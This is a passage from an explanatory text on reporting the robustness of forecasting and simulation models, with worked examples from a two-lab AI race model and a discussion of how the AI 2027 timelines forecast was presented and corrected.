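Leaving out failed runs can also mislead. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, B wins 640, A wins 160, and the simulation crashes in the other 200. "B won 80 percent of runs" is true only of the runs that finished. The modeller should report all three numbers and add that B's share could have been anywhere from 64 to 84 percent if every run had finished. Crashes often cluster at unusual input values, so the unfinished runs might have gone differently from the rest. The report should also include runs that finish but reverse the conclusion, along with the input values that produced them.

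Another mistake is to call a number robust when only the direction of the effect stayed the same across tests. For example, "A 24-month pause robustly cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent" overstates the result from Gan's model of two countries. When the closure rule changed, the pause still lowered the risk, but by much less. The corrected sentence is "The pause lowered the risk under both closure rules, from 80 to 7 percent if the danger ends with the first arrival and from 99 to 79 percent if it lasts until both countries arrive."

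Subtracting one median from another can also produce a false claim. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. His median for the time between the two was about 1.25 years, so it would be wrong to report that he expects the second step to take three years. When distributions have long tails, the medians for each step don't add up to the median for the total. If each of two independent stages is equally likely to take one, two or six years, each has a median of two years, but the median for both together is seven.

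The opposite error is to dismiss a finding because some extreme value reverses it. Arguing that "A wins if it starts ten times ahead, so the result means nothing" would discredit almost any model. It is more useful to report that B wins unless A's lead exceeds 1.74, which is 16 percent above the measured lead of 1.5. If the measurement is accurate to within 5 percent, the evidence rules out that reversal, but if it is accurate only to within 20 percent, the objection is serious. Starting the AI 2027 equations at 15 nanoseconds exposed a real fault in them, but did not by itself show how much that fault affected a forecast that started at 15 minutes.

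### Reporting formats

Modellers in several fields have developed standard formats for describing a model and its tests. The ecologist Volker Grimm and his colleagues published ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a template for describing simulations of interacting individuals, in 2006 and revised it in 2010 and 2020. TRACE, also from ecology, is a format for documenting how a model was built and tested. Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in 2013 for models that inform policy. The Social Simulation Audit Card, by Ye and colleagues, is for simulations in which language models simulate people.

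| Format | What the modeller supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Purpose, entities and their variables, order of events, design concepts, starting state, input data, details of each submodel | Whether anyone tested the model |
| TRACE | The problem, a model description, quality of the data, reasons for the design, code checks, fit to known data, sensitivity tests, comparison with independent data | How strongly to word a particular conclusion |
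| Sensitivity auditing | Answers to seven rules about the model's purpose, assumptions and uncertainty | The layout of the report |
| Social Simulation Audit Card | One claim, the planned changes, criteria for success, effect sizes, a verdict | Whether the simulated people resemble real ones |

For a race, two of the most useful parts of an ODD description are the order of events, which shows whether one lab always moves first, and the starting state, where the modeller has to list every initial value and say where it came from. A TRACE document, which often contains an ODD description, also separates the data used to tune the model from the data kept back to check it, so a model tuned to past growth in AI capability gets little credit for reproducing it.

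Sensitivity auditing has a wider scope than the other formats, because it also examines why someone built the model and how they use it. Its rules tell modellers to:

1. avoid using mathematics to impress or obscure;
2. look for hidden assumptions;
3. check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty;
4. find the sensitive assumptions before critics do;
5. be transparent;
6. make sure the model addresses the right question;
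7. vary the uncertain inputs together.

The third rule applies to ranges that are too wide as well as too narrow. A lab that wants a race model to support its plans might narrow the ranges, while one that wants to avoid regulation might widen them until no conclusion holds. The sixth rule can exclude a model even if it passes every numerical test. For example, the two-lab race model can show which lab finishes first, but a government deciding whether to stop the race would need a model that includes risk.

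### Verdicts on a single claim

The audit card has five steps. The researcher states the claim, lists the changes to test, registers the plan before seeing results, reports the size and uncertainty of each effect, and gives a verdict. The possible verdicts are robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive. Each applies only to the conditions tested. A claim is scope-limited if it holds under some meaningful conditions and fails under others. It is implementation-sensitive if it depends on a choice that should not matter, such as the format of a persona.

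Ye and colleagues apply these verdicts to their simulated network of 100 agents discussing AI regulation. One claim is that agents interact mostly with others who share their opinion. In the starting network with the fewest links between like-minded agents, only 46 percent of interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with about 54 percent in the two others. The claim is therefore scope-limited. When they changed which agents had the most connections, the figure ranged from 69 to 76 percent, so the claim held, but its strength depended on which agents were well connected.

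A report overstates its findings if it treats the absence of a significant effect as proof of robustness. In the first version of their study, Ye and colleagues gave agents either a 30 or a 50 percent chance of being active in each round. The difference had no significant effect on how divided the network became, and they reported that they had detected no sensitivity in the tested range. In the later version, changing this chance had a significant effect with all four language models. With GPT-5.2, showing agents more posts made the network significantly more divided in the first version but had no detectable effect in the second.

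The second version compared runs with matched seeds, which may have revealed effects that chance had hidden, but other changes to the simulation could also explain why the results differed. Anyone who had called the original result "robust to how often agents are active" would have had to withdraw the claim.

Whether a conclusion counts as robust also depends on how much change the researcher will accept. Changing the format of the game's history moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 6.2 percentage points. That is too small to overturn the conclusion that the players usually cooperate, but it could easily overturn the conclusion that cooperation exceeds 95 percent. Ye and colleagues ask researchers to set this tolerance in advance, though they say their own case studies do not count as preregistered audits.

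### Planning the sweep and publishing the runs

Suppose a modeller has to make five choices with two reasonable options each, such as whether to sample a parameter uniformly or log-uniformly, so there are 32 possible versions of the test. If the conclusion holds in half of them, a modeller who has seen the results can report only those 16 and call the conclusion robust. Choosing which versions to report before seeing any results prevents this.

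A plan for a sweep needs only a page or two. It includes the conclusion, the outcome to be measured, the range of each input and the evidence for that range, the design, the number of runs and the smallest difference that matters. It also specifies how the modeller will count crashes and ties, and what result would show that the conclusion had failed. The modeller can post the plan in a public registry or save a dated copy with the code.

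Some changes of plan are reasonable. Newman and colleagues narrowed their ranges after a crop model produced plants with impossibly large leaves, a kind of problem that a modeller cannot always foresee. Pilot runs can catch some of these faults before the plan is final. If a fault appears later, the modeller can change the plan and report the change, giving results for both versions if the original still runs. Tests devised after seeing the results are also worth reporting, as long as they are labelled as exploratory.

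Publishing the code lets others test ranges that the modeller did not consider. Tadepalli published the code for all his figures and tables, so a reader who disagrees with one of his distributions can replace it and recompute the share. The AI Futures Project also published the code for its AI 2027 forecast, which let a reader try a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds.

Researchers should also publish the results of all the runs, in a file with one row per run. Each row should include the input values, the seed, the code version, the outcome and whether the run finished. Ten thousand rows with a dozen numbers each take up about a megabyte, so file size is rarely a good reason to withhold them. In their simulations with language models, Ye and colleagues also save every prompt, every raw reply and a note of whether the program could read it. A race played by language models needs the same records,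 which matter more than the code if the model's provider later withdraws it.

### How the AI 2027 forecast was presented

The criticism of the AI 2027 forecast concerned its presentation as well as its growth curve. A side note in the scenario plotted the measured time horizons of existing models alongside a smooth curve that rose to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, called a version of this graph AI 2027's prediction. When a new AI system's time horizon fell near the curve, Kokotajlo posted that the result was consistent with the prediction, though he said it was far too early to tell.

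But the forecasting model did not produce the curve. The team had drawn a simpler curve in which each doubling took 15 percent less time than the last, compared with 10 percent in the model, because 15 percent put the superhuman coder at roughly the right date. After titotal pointed out the mismatch, Lifland plotted simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the curve did not represent them well. The team apologised and promised to correct the graph.

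Kokotajlo explained that plotting a real run would have taken longer, and that the approximation had seemed good enough given the forecast's uncertainty. That is a reasonable defence of a rough illustration, but a reader who compares new data with the graph will think they are testing the model. A caption saying that the curve was a simpler extrapolation, adjusted to match the story's date, would have prevented this misunderstanding.

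The written description of the model had a similar problem. It presented a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the code never used it and instead took the dates for this step from the forecasters' own estimates. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates and agreed to make this clear.

The scenario's title also misled some readers. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027 when they began writing but had moved to 2028 by the time they published. A footnote on the first page, quoted in the discussion of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, says that the authors' medians were somewhat later and that the scenario shows something like their mode (the single most likely date). The mode can come years before the median if the distribution has a long tail. Lifland said that some readers still focused on exactly 2027, or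 were annoyed that it was not the median.

He also said that the timelines model mostly explained the team's reasoning and did not generate the story. The team finished the model late, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Readers could easily have assumed that the story followed from the model, because the two appeared together.

### Was it right to publish?

titotal objected to more than the errors. He argued that people should not make life decisions based on a model this weak, and that they would do better to look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project replies that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compares the scenario to wargames about an invasion of Taiwan, which can help people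 prepare even though nobody can predict such a war precisely.

The response also reports that, after the team addressed faults found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The team calls this a substantial change but denies that the problems made the model "bad".

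The team's defence is a good argument for publishing an uncertain model, but it does not justify the graph, nor did the team use it that way. The 27-month shift also shows why the wording mattered. "The model's median is 2027" cannot remain true after a correction of that size, but "a superhuman coder could plausibly arrive in 2027" can, because it requires only a modest share of early runs.

Lifland had hesitated to stress how many of the inputs were intuitive guesses, because he thought some readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. Some might, but if the guesses are left unclear, readers who discover them later may stop trusting even the parts that rest on data. Listing which inputs come from measurements and which from judgement would let readers discount only the judgements.

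### Model output and overall judgement

The team drew a clearer line when it published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project uses the term "all-things-considered forecasts" for forecasts that include adjustments made outside the model. Lifland had published both kinds:

| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall judgement |
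|---|---|---|
| Median date for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Date by which an automated coder is 90 percent likely | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance that superintelligence follows within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance that superintelligence follows within three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the date of the automated coder later, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. But he made the next stage faster, partly because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up computer hardware design and production. A reader who thinks data will not be a problem can ignore that part of the adjustment and start from late 2030. Readers could not have separated his judgement from the model's result if he had published only the mid-2032 date.

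No sweep of the model can test these adjustments, because they concern things outside it. They can be tested only against later events. In April 2025, Lifland had also chosen a later date than his model, 2030 instead of December 2028, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. The group's forecasts then moved earlier. Now that its forecasters expect even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, both adjustments seem to have been in the wrong direction. Two related cases are too few to show whether forecasters should adjust their models' results, but Lifland's record lets readers track how often such adjustments improve a forecast.

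Kokotajlo made the opposite choice in December. His intuition suggested an earlier date than the model did, but he mostly followed the model.

Journalists can still misattribute results that are clearly labeled. Lifland told AXRP that the model's website at first showed results for his inputs, and that journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo even though Lifland's name was next to the graphs. The group later displayed Kokotajlo's results first. It wrote in January 2026 that news articles about the new forecasts contained substantial errors. A sentence is harder to misquote if it includes the forecaster, the milestone and the type of forecast, as in "With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for an automated coder is late 2030, and his own median is mid-2032."

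### A sample report on the two-lab race

A report on a small model can be short. This one covers the two-lab race, with new ranges centred on the original values:

> Lab B starts behind lab A, but both grow exponentially and B grows faster. With a lead of 1.5 for A, a growth ratio of 1.12 and a finish at 100 times A's starting level, B finishes first, in late June 2030, 48 days before A. B wins if the ratio of its growth rate to A's exceeds 1 + ln(lead)/ln(finish). The test varied all three quantities together and independently, with the lead ranging uniformly from 1.3 to 1.7, the growth ratio uniformly from 1.04 to 1.20, and the finish log-uniformly from 50 to 200 times A's starting level. These ranges are illustrative and do not come from measurements. B wins in 70 percent of combinations, but this is not the probability that B will win. Lowering the range of growth ratios by 0.04 reduces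 the share to 45 percent. Both shares come directly from the formula, so they have no Monte Carlo error. Within the original ranges, B always wins if it grows at least 14 percent faster than A and always loses if it grows less than 4.9 percent faster. Between those values, the winner depends on the lead and the finish. With the starting values above, slowing both labs by 11 percent leaves B the winner but delays its finish until after the end of 2030. The winner also depends on the form of the equations, since A wins the original race by 18 days if a lab's growth rate rises by 15 percent each time its level doubles. The test did not include chance events, learning between the labs or a third competitor.
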